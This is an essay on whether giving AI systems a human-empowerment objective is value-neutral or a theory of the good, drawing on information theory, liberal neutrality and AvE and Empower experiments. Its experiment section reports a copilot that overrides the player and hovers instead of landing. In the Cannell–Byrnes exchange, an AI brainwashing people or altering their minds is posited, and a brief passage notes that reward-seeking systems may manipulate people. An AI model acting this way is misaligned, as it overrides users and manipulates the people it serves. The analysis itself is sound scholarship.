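# Is human empowerment a value-neutral objective for AI or a substantive theory of the good?

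## What empowerment means and what it would take for it to be neutral

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much an agent (anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot) can influence what happens next. Some researchers propose giving AI systems an empowerment objective, which is an instruction to raise the empowerment of the people they serve. Such a system would enlarge a person's option set, meaning the outcomes she can bring about from her current situation, and leave the choice among them to her.

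A more familiar alternative to the proposal is to find out what people want and help them get it. In one version, the assistance game, the system starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this works only if she has a true set of preferences and her behaviour is enough to identify it, and they doubt both. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists the same problems: preferences change, observation does not identify them, and predictions about them stay uncertain. For example, a man who eats lunch at his desk every day may love his work, fear his manager or dislike the canteen, and an observer who sees only the lunches cannot tell which. A system that guesses wrong will then serve the wrong goal. Giving him a second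 place to eat, however, would do him some good on at least one of these readings and no obvious harm on the others.

An AI can shift gradually from guessing what a person wants to widening her options. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the less confident the system is in its estimate of a person's preferences, the more weight it gives to preserving her future options. The paper adds that an assistant's behaviour shapes what its user believes and wants, so counting the external options open to her can miss a narrowing of her outlook.

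The proposal is attractive largely because it appears impartial. *Model-Based Soft Maximization* describes a system that raises people's ability to bring about "any possible conditions a human might happen to desire". Such a system seems to suit a monk and a stockbroker equally well, since it need not know which of them it is serving. Whether it does suit both depends on exactly what it measures and what "neutral" means.

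### Counting influence in bits

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) defined empowerment mathematically. The definition comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets out a signal that may differ from it. Here the agent's actions are the signal sent, and the state the agent perceives some steps later is the signal received.

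The central quantity is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here, it is how much an observer's uncertainty about the next state falls, on average, when she learns what the agent did. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers.

This amount varies with how often the agent takes each action, and habits ought not to count against a person's range. Someone who always leaves by the front door still has a back door. Klyubin and his co-authors therefore take the highest value that mutual information can reach under any mixture of actions. Engineers call that value the channel capacity:

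E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action, S is the resulting state, H(S) is the uncertainty about the state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains when the action is known. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. Empowerment in this sense describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, and each door reliably leads to a different room. If she is equally likely to pick any door, she is equally likely to end up in any of the four rooms, and an observer who knows which door she picked can tell which room she entered. Her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

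If two of the doors lead to the same room, she still has four actions but only three results. Choosing evenly among the doors would give 1.5 bits, because she would reach the shared room half the time. The capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, which she gets by making the three rooms equally likely, so the duplicate door adds nothing. Klyubin et al. give the example of an agent that has a hundred actions but perceives the same result from all of them, and therefore has no control whatsoever.

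Empowerment also falls when a person's means of acting are unreliable. A perfect on/off switch for a lamp gives 1 bit. If 10% of the time the switch leaves the lamp in the opposite state from the one the person chose, knowing her choice still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp's state, so the capacity falls by nearly half, to about 0.53 bits. At a failure rate of 50% the capacity is zero. At 100% it is a full bit again, because a person who knows the switch always does the reverse can control the lamp as easily as with a working switch.

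These sums do not depend on what kind of rooms the doors open on. The four-door hall yields 2 bits whether the doors open on a library, a garden, a chapel and a kitchen or on four coal cellars that she can tell apart.

### A "universal" utility function

Klyubin and his co-authors saw it as an advantage that the measure does not depend on content. A designer normally has to write a new utility function, a formula that ranks situations as better or worse, for each machine and task. They looked for one that would fit any body in any environment, and their central hypothesis was that a "local and universal utility function" exists which helps individuals of all species to survive. They proposed channel capacity because a designer can compute it without knowing the task or what the actions and states mean.

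One of their experiments shows how much this universality leaves open. An agent on an endless grid can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. When the experimenters added a box that the agent could push, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now also determine where the box ended up. When they removed the box from what the agent could perceive, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits in every cell. The grid, the box and the agent's movements were the same in both runs, and the experimenters had changed only which outcomes counted as different.

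The 2005 claim was about biology and robot design, and the title qualifies it with "all else being equal". Some of the supporting examples go beyond this scope. The paper notes that people and even states strive for money, power and control, and it recommends "actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control" to anyone who does not know what to do. This is easy to accept as a remark about chimpanzees or board games, but a friar under a vow of poverty would reject it as advice, and he need not be confused to do so.

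### From the agent's own options to someone else's

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, made a robot responsible for a human's empowerment, the step that matters for AI systems that serve people. They started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, under which a robot must protect humans, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. A machine cannot follow such laws without understanding words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute. Salge and Polani replaced these words with three channel capacities. Human empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to her own senses, and the robot chooses its behaviour to raise it. Robot empowerment, measured from the robot's actions to its own sensors, stands in for self-preservation. Transfer empowerment, measured from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, gives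 the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it and to react to her predictably.

In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path. The robot can interrupt the beam with its body without being harmed. When the person is near enough to walk through the gap, human empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam. The robot needed no rule about lasers, and no separate rule against letting people die, because the dead can't affect what happens and so have zero empowerment.

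The robot in this simulation also had no information about whether the person wanted to go through. This makes the approach attractive when wants are hard to read, but it also makes the robot's behaviour depend more on the designer's choices. Salge and Polani acknowledge several of these choices and do not offer their measures as a complete ethics for robots. The designer has to set a time horizon, and a robot with a short one can stop a bullet but will assign no value to a restriction whose benefits come years later, such as an environmental law. The designer also chooses which senses to model. If the model includes only the person's perception of her position, the robot will protect her mobility; if it includes sight, the robot will also protect the views open to her. For a bedridden patient who spends the day at a window, the first model covers almost nothing she cares about. Finally,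 the designer must weigh the three capacities against one another. Salge and Polani would expect a bit of human empowerment to be worth more than a bit of transfer empowerment, but that weighting cannot be derived from the measures themselves.

### Neutral in its reasons, its effects or its treatment

Political philosophers have long disputed whether a state should be neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning people's ideas of what makes a life worth living. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most of them know whether they are for or against neutrality but are confused about what it is. The distinctions they have drawn are also useful outside politics. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) applies them to private AI developers, although an AI assistant, unlike a state, does not tax or imprison people.

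In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten notes that every policy has reasons behind it, as well as content and consequences, and that one can look for neutrality in each.

Neutrality of justification concerns a government's reasons for its policies. A government violates it by establishing a church because it believes that church's creed is true, but not by establishing the same church to strengthen citizens' loyalty to the state, since that reason involves no judgment about the creed. Members of other churches would hardly consider the result neutral, and Patten takes the case as evidence that the standard is too permissive. The American philosopher John Rawls endorsed a closely related standard, neutrality of aim, under which the state should do nothing with the intention of favouring one comprehensive view of life over another.

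Neutrality of effects requires that a policy make no way of life easier or harder to pursue than another. Hardly any policy meets this standard. For example, a guarantee of religious freedom makes it easier to leave a strict sect, so strict sects lose members they would have kept under a harsher law. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that Rawls considered this kind of neutrality "undoubtedly impossible", and Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, agrees that no feasible set of laws could achieve it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, a critic of the neutral state, also thought full neutrality unattainable, but added that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Fisher and her co-authors build on that remark when they recommend that AI developers approximate neutrality.

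Neutrality of treatment, Patten's own proposal, depends on the content of a policy, which must give each way of life the same kind and amount of help, however it fares afterwards. In his example, a town opens a public field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so the cricketers never have enough players for a proper game. The town has treated both groups alike, with very unequal effects. A tax of 15% on the goods that one way of life requires and 25% on those of its rival would be unequal treatment even if it changed nobody's habits.

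An empowerment objective will certainly not be neutral in its effects. Having more options makes it easier for people to leave any way of life, and the ways of life that depend on people staying will suffer most. This is a weak objection, since freedom of religion isn't neutral in its effects either, for the same reason, though the size of the effect may still matter.

Neutrality of treatment is harder to judge. Patten allows the state to help with goods that nearly every way of life uses, such as a fire service that protects a synagogue as it would any other building. A defender of empowerment can say that options are useful in the same way. Rawls's primary goods, the liberties, opportunities and income that people are presumed to need whatever their plans, rest on a similar thought. A critic might prefer another of Patten's examples, an expensive lacrosse stadium that a town pays for out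 of general taxes. Anyone may use it, but it does little for residents who dislike lacrosse. This comparison is stronger if some people have no use for more options or are burdened by them. It also echoes an old complaint that liberal states favour individualistic lives because they ignore the social part of our good, which Kymlicka (1989) argues against in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*. The same complaint could be made about a measure of what each person can bring about by her own actions.

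As for justification, the same machine can have two quite different defences. Freeman describes the corresponding split among liberals. Kant and Mill prized autonomy or individuality as a good in itself, and he concludes that a liberalism on that basis is not neutral even in its justification. Rawls later argued that citizens need the capacity to form and pursue their own plans in order to take part in social cooperation, whatever their convictions. Transposed to AI, the first defence is that a self-directed life is a better life. The second is that nobody knows what a given person wants, and that whatever it is, she will probably need room to pursue it. The second has a fair claim to neutrality of justification. It also contains a factual assumption in the words "whatever it is", and people who want a settled role, or want to rely on somebody else, are in a position to dispute it. (Patten,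 for his part, defends neutrality itself from a value that he admits is not neutral, a fair opportunity for self-determination.)

### Theories of the good

On the opposing view, empowerment amounts to a theory of the good, meaning an account of what makes a life go well, which people with other ideals could reasonably reject. Hedonists hold that the good is pleasure, and others hold that it is getting what one wants. Perfectionists hold that some activities, states or relationships are good in themselves, not because somebody desires or enjoys them (*Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). In politics, perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote some ways of living because they are better.

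Many perfectionists believe that there are several good ways to live, incompatible with one another and none of them best. As Hurka (2021) observes in *Perfectionism*, the doctrine favours liberty if it counts autonomy or self-direction among the goods. Raz combined perfectionism with liberty in this way, rejecting the neutral state while remaining a liberal. An AI system that widened people's choices because choosing is part of a good life would therefore be perfectionist. It would be acting on a theory of the good even if it left many ways of life open and didn't tell people which to choose.

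We can test what an empowerment objective assumes by asking how the system should respond to a woman who says she has enough options. If it keeps adding them, it treats options as good for her whether or not she wants them, as a perfectionist theory of the good would. If it stops, it is acting on a stated preference, which the design was meant to avoid. The defender's best reply is that people change their minds, so she may welcome next year an option she ignores today, and having it in the meantime does her no harm. That reply is sound as long as unwanted options are in fact harmless.

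### What "first principles" can mean

Supporters sometimes add that empowerment comes from first principles. Heitzig and Potham, who derive a measure of human power from axioms, say they aim to "derive all formulas from first principles", and the 2005 function was called "universal", which suggests a similar claim. The phrase "from first principles" can mean three things, some much stronger than others.

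The most modest sense of neutrality is that the system needs no preference data. This is true of channel capacity, which can be calculated from a model of which actions lead to which states, a time horizon and a list of the states that count as different.

The phrase can also mean that a formula follows by proof from axioms. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept the formula, but the proof gives no reason to accept the axioms, which may be ethical. For example, Heitzig and Potham include an aversion to inequalities of power among their axioms, which they openly present as desirable properties.

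The strongest version of the neutrality claim is that the objective contains no value premises at all. The fact that empowerment can be computed without preference data does not support this claim. A robot told to keep everybody indoors needs only a floor plan and some door sensors, not data about what anyone wants, but the instruction is still not value-free. Similarly, a prison governor could use Salge and Polani's formula to have a robot minimise each prisoner's empowerment, while a care home could use the same formula to have a robot increase each resident's. The formula does not determine whether to raise or lower empowerment, whose empowerment to measure, how far ahead to look or which differences between states to count.

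Empowerment as an objective would still depend on a value premise even if, as a defender may answer, almost everyone values more power for ordinary people. That agreement would make the premise widely acceptable.

A value premise need not include a theory of the good. For example, a government can act on the premise "Treat people alike" without ranking the lives its citizens lead. Neutrality of justification excludes only that ranking. An empowerment objective could therefore contain several value judgements and still be neutral in its reasons, provided that none of them rests on the idea that a life with more options is better.

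## A flight copilot and a coding assistant trained to widen a person's options

The robot that shielded a person from a laser existed only in a simulation. In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) say they were the first to use empowerment successfully with real people. Polani, who had helped define the measure in 2005, was on the team.

The assistant was meant to be useful even when it could not tell what a person wanted. In one illustration, a robot operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that she is heading for B and opens only B. A robot that aims to increase her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because A is too small for her, and D because D leads to the same place as C.

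Du and her co-authors first compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the person wanted to go. One version kept a list of possible goals and revised how likely each one was as she moved. Another, the empowerment assistant, moved the blocks to increase the number of different positions that she and the blocks could end up in. When the person was boxed in at the centre of the grid, the guessing assistant did best with a list of two goals, one of which was right. It then succeeded every time, and she needed 2.57 steps on average. It succeeded in only 50% of trials when the list covered every square, and in 55% when the list contained two wrong goals. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though she took 4.8 steps.

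The guessing assistant failed by pushing a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. She then stood still beside it, waiting, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal. The experiment is fair evidence for the proposal when goals are many or hard to list, but Du and colleagues recommend inferring goals when they are few and known.

### Twenty players and a lunar lander

For the trial with people they used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft with a main engine and side thrusters and tries to set it down between two flags. The player shared the controls with a copilot, a program that received the player's inputs and could override them. The copilot learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward:

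R = R₀ + c × E

R₀ is the ordinary reward for the task, E is an estimate of the player's empowerment, and c is a weight the designers choose. A baseline copilot learned from R₀ alone.

R₀ already rewarded both copilots for landing at the flags, although neither could see them and each had to infer the flags' position from the player's last 20 inputs. The trial therefore tested whether a bonus for widening the player's options improves a copilot that is already rewarded for landing. It did not test an assistant with no information about what the player wants.

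Calculating a channel capacity at every moment of a fast game would take too long, so the team used a faster measure. The program simulates ten flights from the craft's current state with random control inputs, then uses the variance of their end points to measure how widely they are scattered. The reasoning is that a craft under control can still go many ways, while one about to crash cannot.

More scatter does not always mean more control, however. Suppose five flights end 10 metres to the left of a point and five end 10 metres to the right. The variance is 100, but there are only two outcomes to choose between, or 1 bit. If the ten flights end at ten spots a metre apart, the variance is only about 8, but there are ten outcomes, or 3.3 bits. Random gusts of wind would also increase the scatter without giving the player more control. Du and colleagues call the measure coarse and acknowledge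 that it assumes the same noise everywhere.

The first tests used simulated pilots with various defects. A pilot that took the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of rounds when flying alone, 8.5% with the baseline copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the empowerment bonus made almost no difference.

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 rounds of practice. The experimenters balanced the order of the two copilots across players and did not tell them how the copilots differed. On average the players landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the baseline copilot and in 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The players' comments suggest that the empowerment copilot helped by slowing and steadying the craft. It also gave them less control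 over the side thrusters, but most players could manage with the control they had.

Players also rated both copilots on a scale from 1 to 7. On whether they had sufficient control over the craft, they gave the empowerment copilot 4.7 and the baseline 3.6. This difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the survey's seven questions, which is needed because asking more questions makes it more likely that one shows a difference by chance. Only the difference in whether the copilot made parts of the task easier remained significant (6.4 against 5.55). On average, players agreed slightly (4.5) that the empowerment copilot often overrode useful controls, although they agreed more strongly that the baseline did.

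The firmest result is that people landed more often. Everyone knew in advance that landing was the goal, so this is weaker evidence than one might expect about whether people felt more in control.

### Why the copilot would not land

The results depended heavily on the weight c. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and kept 0.001, which performed best. They report that a higher weight generally made the copilot prioritize keeping the craft steady. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

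The report of hovering comes from Du and colleagues, not from the earlier paper whose copilot they built on. In that paper, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) designed a copilot for the same game that discarded the actions it rated poorly and chose, from those left, the one closest to the player's input. It learned from task reward alone, so it had no empowerment term that could be set too high.

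If empowerment has enough weight in the reward, a copilot scores higher by hovering than by landing. A craft in the air can still go to many places, but landing ends the round, so its empowerment falls to zero. Suppose, for illustration, that a landing earns 100 points and each moment in the air earns 4 points multiplied by c, the weight on empowerment. In a round of 1,000 moments, hovering to the end earns 4 points if c is 0.001 and 4,000 if c is 1. The copilot therefore does better to land at the lower weight but to stay in the air at the higher one, even when the player is plainly trying to land.

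The same thing will happen with any goal that requires finishing something. A woman who buys a house can no longer spend the money on anything else, and one who accepts a job turns down others. An assistant that scored decisions only by the options they left open would count both as losses and might get in the way. It would be useless to people who give up options on purpose, such as by locking away their savings.

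The stand-in measure is also flawed because it rates the craft's state and ignores the player's control over it. The simulated flights start from wherever the craft is and use random inputs, so a copilot can score well while ignoring the player completely, provided it keeps the craft somewhere with plenty of room to manoeuvre. A better measure would track how much the player's own inputs, passed through the copilot, affect the craft's movements. A copilot that ignored the player would score poorly on this measure, but the score would still fall to zero on landing.

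The designers set c to decide how much finishing a task should count against remaining free to do something else. In the game, they could choose its value by counting landings, because every player is trying to land. Outside a game, c would be a normative parameter, a number that someone has to set by an ethical choice. People who like to settle things early would want a lower value than people who are wary of commitment. Du and colleagues note that people may differ, individually and by culture, in the balance they need between autonomy and assistance, and they suggest that sociologists, philosophers and psychologists study the question.

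### Writing the obvious part of a program

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They complained that such assistants write too much. A programmer accepts a long block of code because most of it looks right, then spends time fixing the part that rests on a wrong assumption.

Their method, called Empower, teaches an assistant to write what is obvious and then stop. The method picks a random point in each existing program used for training. A language model then estimates how probable each following token (a word, symbol or fragment of a word) is, given everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole continuation, which shrinks as the continuation grows. The method finds the longest continuation whose likelihood is still above 2 to the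 power of −η, where η is a threshold that the designers set, and trains the assistant to produce exactly that much.

For example, suppose a programmer has typed "for i in", and the program continues with "range(n):" and a new line. The model might give the four tokens of "range(n):" probabilities of 95%, 99%, 90% and 97%, which multiply to 82%. The first word of the new line depends on what the loop is for, so the model might give it only 20%, which lowers the product to 16%. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which puts the limit at 80%, so the assistant would finish "range(n):" and leave the next line to the programmer. In their study with people, they set η to 4, which puts the limit at about 6%, so the assistant would also write the first word of the next line and stop only at a second word that is as hard to predict.

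The link with empowerment is that predictable text gives its writer little influence. If anyone could have foreseen the next token, learning what it is says almost nothing new about how the program will turn out. Ellis and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the next token a person writes, X, and the text that comes later, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) ≤ H(X)

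Effective empowerment cannot exceed H(X), the uncertainty about the next token. The method estimates this uncertainty from a single case, based on how low a probability the model gave the token the writer actually chose. The assistant writes the text where the estimate is low.

Unlike the 2005 measure, this variant depends on what a person is likely to do, so predictable habits lower her score. In the hall with four doors, a woman who always leaves by the front door has 2 bits of empowerment on the old measure and none on the new one. An assistant built like Empower would take her out by the front door without waiting for her to choose. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains effective empowerment with two people locked in separate rooms, where the one who has a key has more of it even if she never uses the key. That example fits the older measure better, because under the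 formula above, a key that its holder would certainly never use adds nothing.

Empower therefore needs no ratings or statement of anyone's goals, but it needs a model of what people usually do. A lay summary published with the 2026 conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes the training text as what the assistant "is confident every human would write". In the experiments, a language model made this judgment. Even the training programs, which stood in for human writing, were another language model's attempts at 4,138 programming problems.

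A designer who adopts this rule has decided that the choices worth leaving to people are the ones a language model cannot predict. The rule works well for the repetitive code that every program needs, but less well when an unpredictable choice is unimportant or a predictable one is important. The name of a variable is hard to predict and seldom matters. A form that offers only "male" and "female" may be very easy to predict, but some of the people who have to fill it in will care about it a great deal. The mathematics allows for the first mismatch, since uncertainty is only an upper limit on influence. The second depends on what we count as important, which the formula leaves out.

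The rule also suits some programmers better than others. The suggestions are usually what a programmer with common habits was about to type, while one with unusual habits has to read and reject more of them. Both get the same assistant on the same terms, much as Patten's cricketers and softball players get the same public field.

### What eighteen programmers preferred

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on a simulated programmer, a language model that accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The simulated programmer worked on 554 problems from programming competitions. Assistants trained with Empower raised its success rate by an average of 192%, to nearly three times its rate with a baseline assistant trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability.

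The researchers also scored each correct solution by how little effort it took, and they counted writing a token as five times the effort of reading one. This is reasonable for someone who wants the program finished. But a student learning to program, or a hobbyist who enjoys it, might regard the writing as the point and would not want an assistant to treat it as effort to be saved.

Eighteen people took part in the study with human programmers. Each worked on one of two problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from both participants and researchers. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

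| | Trained with Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Share who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

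The difference in enjoyment is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015), and the difference in acceptance is even less likely to be, but the difference in relevance could well be. Participants rejected more than 90% of the suggestions from each assistant. The trained assistant made fewer suggestions, so participants accepted slightly fewer from it in total, roughly 17 against 21. Its suggestions were also about half as long, and people may just like short suggestions. The study did not test this with a third assistant whose suggestions were equally short but stopped at arbitrary points.

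The lay summary offers another interpretation, that people like an assistant that does the easy tasks and leaves them "to do the interesting work". This may well be true of the people who took part. But the interpretation equates the predictable part of a job with the dull part, and some people find routine work restful.

The 78% is the main evidence that the assistant is good for its users, and it measures preference. Ellis and colleagues kept people's preferences out of the training, but they also used them to choose which version to test. They set the threshold at 4 because participants in a pilot study tended to like it.

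This mostly supports the defender of neutrality. If the participants had preferred the wordier assistant, it is hard to imagine the researchers telling them that they were mistaken about their own good. A perfectionist who thought that people ought to make their own decisions could have said so. By relying on what users prefer, the researchers treat empowerment as a means, and justifying it does not require believing that a life with more decisions is a better life. But the claim to first principles then holds only in its most modest sense, that the training itself used no preference data.

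Ellis and colleagues give good practical reasons for not training the assistant directly on preferences, even if preferences are what finally count: human feedback is expensive, people's values change and are hard to write down as a reward, and a system rewarded for pleasing people may learn to manipulate them. These reasons support empowerment as a substitute for preferences, which the designers would use if they could measure them safely. That is a weaker position than holding that options are what an assistant should aim at.

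### Saving options and spending them

Both systems help with tasks that last minutes. Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* defends the objective over a far longer timescale, for AI systems more intelligent than people. He argues that nearly all goals first call for staying alive and gaining knowledge, wealth and influence. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence, and some have proved versions of it for simple mathematical models of agents. If it holds, an AI that increases a person's power today also serves her long-term values, without needing to know what they are.

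The "almost" in the title reflects Cannell's view that empowerment can stand in only for the long-term part of what people want. He grants that a system built on it would favour saving over spending. To allow for this, he would have the AI learn people's short-term wants directly or adjust its discount rate (how much less a benefit counts the further off it is) to match theirs.

He has also responded to the hovering lander, saying that it hovers because the game is short. If the craft had limited fuel and the crew had years of work ahead of them on the ground, landing safely would be the best way to keep their options open. That is right about such a crew, but it does not help a pilot who wants to land, hand in her licence and never fly again. A longer horizon gives an assistant more reason to accept steps that lead to more options later, but no reason to accept a step that leads to none.

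Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI safety, replied under the essay that he doubted the concept was clear enough to extend to strange cases. He had no idea, for example, how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. His more important objection was that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI with an empowerment objective would favor different outcomes for them than they want for themselves. It would prefer that they accumulate resources and never spend them, and that they come to agree that they should.

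Byrnes and Cannell's exchange was partly about why people care about things like fun and social status. People might have an inborn drive for power and learn that status serves it, or they might have an inborn drive for status, which evolved because status tends to bring power. Byrnes rejected the first account and accepted the second, and Cannell replied that he mostly meant the second. That concession weakens Cannell's case, because on the second account people do not pursue status or fun for the sake of power, so they have no reason to give up fun just because it stops being useful.

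Byrnes also asked how the formula would distinguish two things an AI might do on a Monday. It could gather resources and give them to a person on Tuesday, or it could brainwash her into being hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday she gathers more for herself. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than a human would do better to create the wealth itself. This shows only that the brainwashing is inefficient, not that it is wrong, and his essay allows that the efficient course may change. Our minds could eventually become the limit on our empowerment, he writes, and the AI would then seek to alter them, probably in our long-term interest. He also defends fun on the grounds that much of it seems related to empowerment, so fun, "especially in moderation", may not be a waste. This makes empowerment the standard for judging other values, and anyone who thinks fun needs no such justification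 can reasonably reject that standard.

Cannell has suggested stopping the endless saving by telling the AI to maximise people's power as of a certain date, say 2048, and to disregard what they do with it afterwards. Byrnes agreed that this would solve the particular problem of an AI that never lets people spend. But somebody would have to choose the date, and people who are old or ill in the meantime would want an early one.

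Using learned values for the short term and empowerment for the long term faces a more general difficulty, because many of the things people want for their own sake lie far in the future. A man may hope that his village will still hold its summer festival in eighty years, and he may care about this more than about anything he will do next week. Giving his grandchildren more power would help them keep the festival going if they wanted to, but it would equally help them leave. To take his side, an assistant would have to learn his long-term values, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary.

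## Pattanaik and Xu's theorem: counting options without judging them

An assistant that doesn't know whether a man's grandchildren will want to keep the village festival going can still count the things they could do. If it can measure the size of their option set without ranking the options, it can give them more options without siding with the grandchildren who stay or the ones who leave. Liberal political philosophers want such a measure for a similar reason. As Garnett (2015) explains in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, many of them believe that a state should avoid reducing its citizens' freedom and should stay neutral in at least some of their disputes about how to live. Such a state must compare amounts of freedom without taking sides in those disputes.

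The best-known result comes from *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, by the economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990). They proposed three axioms that they considered plausible, and proved that anyone who accepts all three must compare option sets only by counting the options in each. They called this rule "naive". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees 2004), Pattanaik and Xu regarded the theorem as a kind of impossibility result, because such a crude rule suggests that something is wrong with the axioms.

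### Three axioms

Let A and B be sets of mutually exclusive options, any of which the person can have by choosing it. A ≽ B means that A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same amount.

The first axiom is indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with only one option has no choice, so all sets with one member tie. A town with only a train and a town with only a bus give their residents equal freedom of transport.

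The second, strict monotonicity, is that two options are better than one: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. If the town with the train also gets a bus, its residents have more freedom than before.

The third, independence, is that adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, where z is in neither A nor B. For example, if both towns get a ferry, the town that ranked higher before still ranks higher.

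Pattanaik and Xu also assume that the ranking is transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C.

### Why the axioms leave only counting

To see why sets of equal size must tie, suppose one town has a train and a bus, and another has a ferry and a tram. The first axiom gives {train} ~ {ferry}, and independence lets us add the bus to both, so {train, bus} ~ {ferry, bus}. The first axiom also gives {bus} ~ {tram}, and adding the ferry to both gives {ferry, bus} ~ {ferry, tram}. By transitivity, {train, bus} ~ {ferry, tram}.

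Each step replaced one option with another and left the amount of freedom unchanged. This works in larger sets too, since independence lets us add the same options to both sides, one at a time. We can therefore turn any set of five options into any other set of five through a series of replacements, so the two sets must offer the same amount of freedom.

For sets of different sizes we need the second axiom, which gives {train, bus} ≻ {train}. Adding the same options to both sides preserves the difference, so an extra option always means more freedom, however many there are already. To compare a set of five with a set of three, take any three of the five. They tie with the other set, and putting back the remaining two increases freedom twice. The larger set therefore wins, and the only ranking that satisfies the axioms is

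A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

where |A| is the number of options in A.

Foster, in *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, relaxes the axioms one at a time to see which matters most. If we require only that an extra option not reduce freedom, the only new ranking allowed is one on which all sets tie. If we also require independence only when adding options, not when removing them, we can count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. None of these rankings depends on what the options are. Foster concludes that the key axiom is the first, which ranks all single-option sets equally.

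Foster shows that if sets of one and two options are comparable, the first and third axioms are consistent with three rankings: more options mean more freedom, fewer options mean more freedom, or all sets tie. The second axiom selects the first ranking. Hardly anyone would object to that ranking as a claim about the amount of freedom. But Ryan (2012) notes in *Freedom of Opportunity* that an economist can rank either the extent of freedom or its value. A designer who tells an AI system to maximise the count has moved from extent to value, and the theorem does not justify that move.

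### Terrible options, two cars and a traffic light

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the size of a set is not enough to measure freedom. If we only count options, a woman with three that she considers terrible is as free as a woman with three that she considers excellent. Sen also attacked the first axiom, in a passage that Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) quote in *Ranking Sets of Objects*. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office in two situations, one where he may only walk and another where he may only hop on one leg. He thought it absurd to conclude that he has the same effective freedom in both. His own theory, the capabilities approach, includes a judgement about which options people have reason to value.

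A defender of counting can answer that having better options is not the same as having more of them, just as a better library may hold fewer books. Garnett makes a similar point, and it is correct about measurement. But an AI system that maximises the count also acts on it. It will treat giving a woman three terrible options and giving her three excellent ones as equally good, and will choose four terrible ones over either.

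Pattanaik and Xu worried instead about options that are nearly the same. The first axiom gives {train} ~ {blue car}. If we add a red car to both sets, independence gives {train, red car} ~ {blue car, red car}. Yet a person with a train and a car surely has more freedom of choice than a person with two cars that differ only in colour. Pattanaik and Xu therefore suggested giving up independence.

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Suppose a London driver stops at ten red lights a day and a believer attends one service a week. The lights then restrict the driver 3,650 times a year, while the ban would stop the believer only 52 times. By this count of restricted acts, Albania is freer. Taylor concluded that we cannot compare freedoms without judging how much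 they matter to human purposes. The best reply is that to stamp out a religion, a government must control printing, schooling and private meetings as well as close churches, and a full count would include all of these restrictions. Britain may well be freer by that count, but we don't need it to know that banning religion is a worse restriction than traffic lights.

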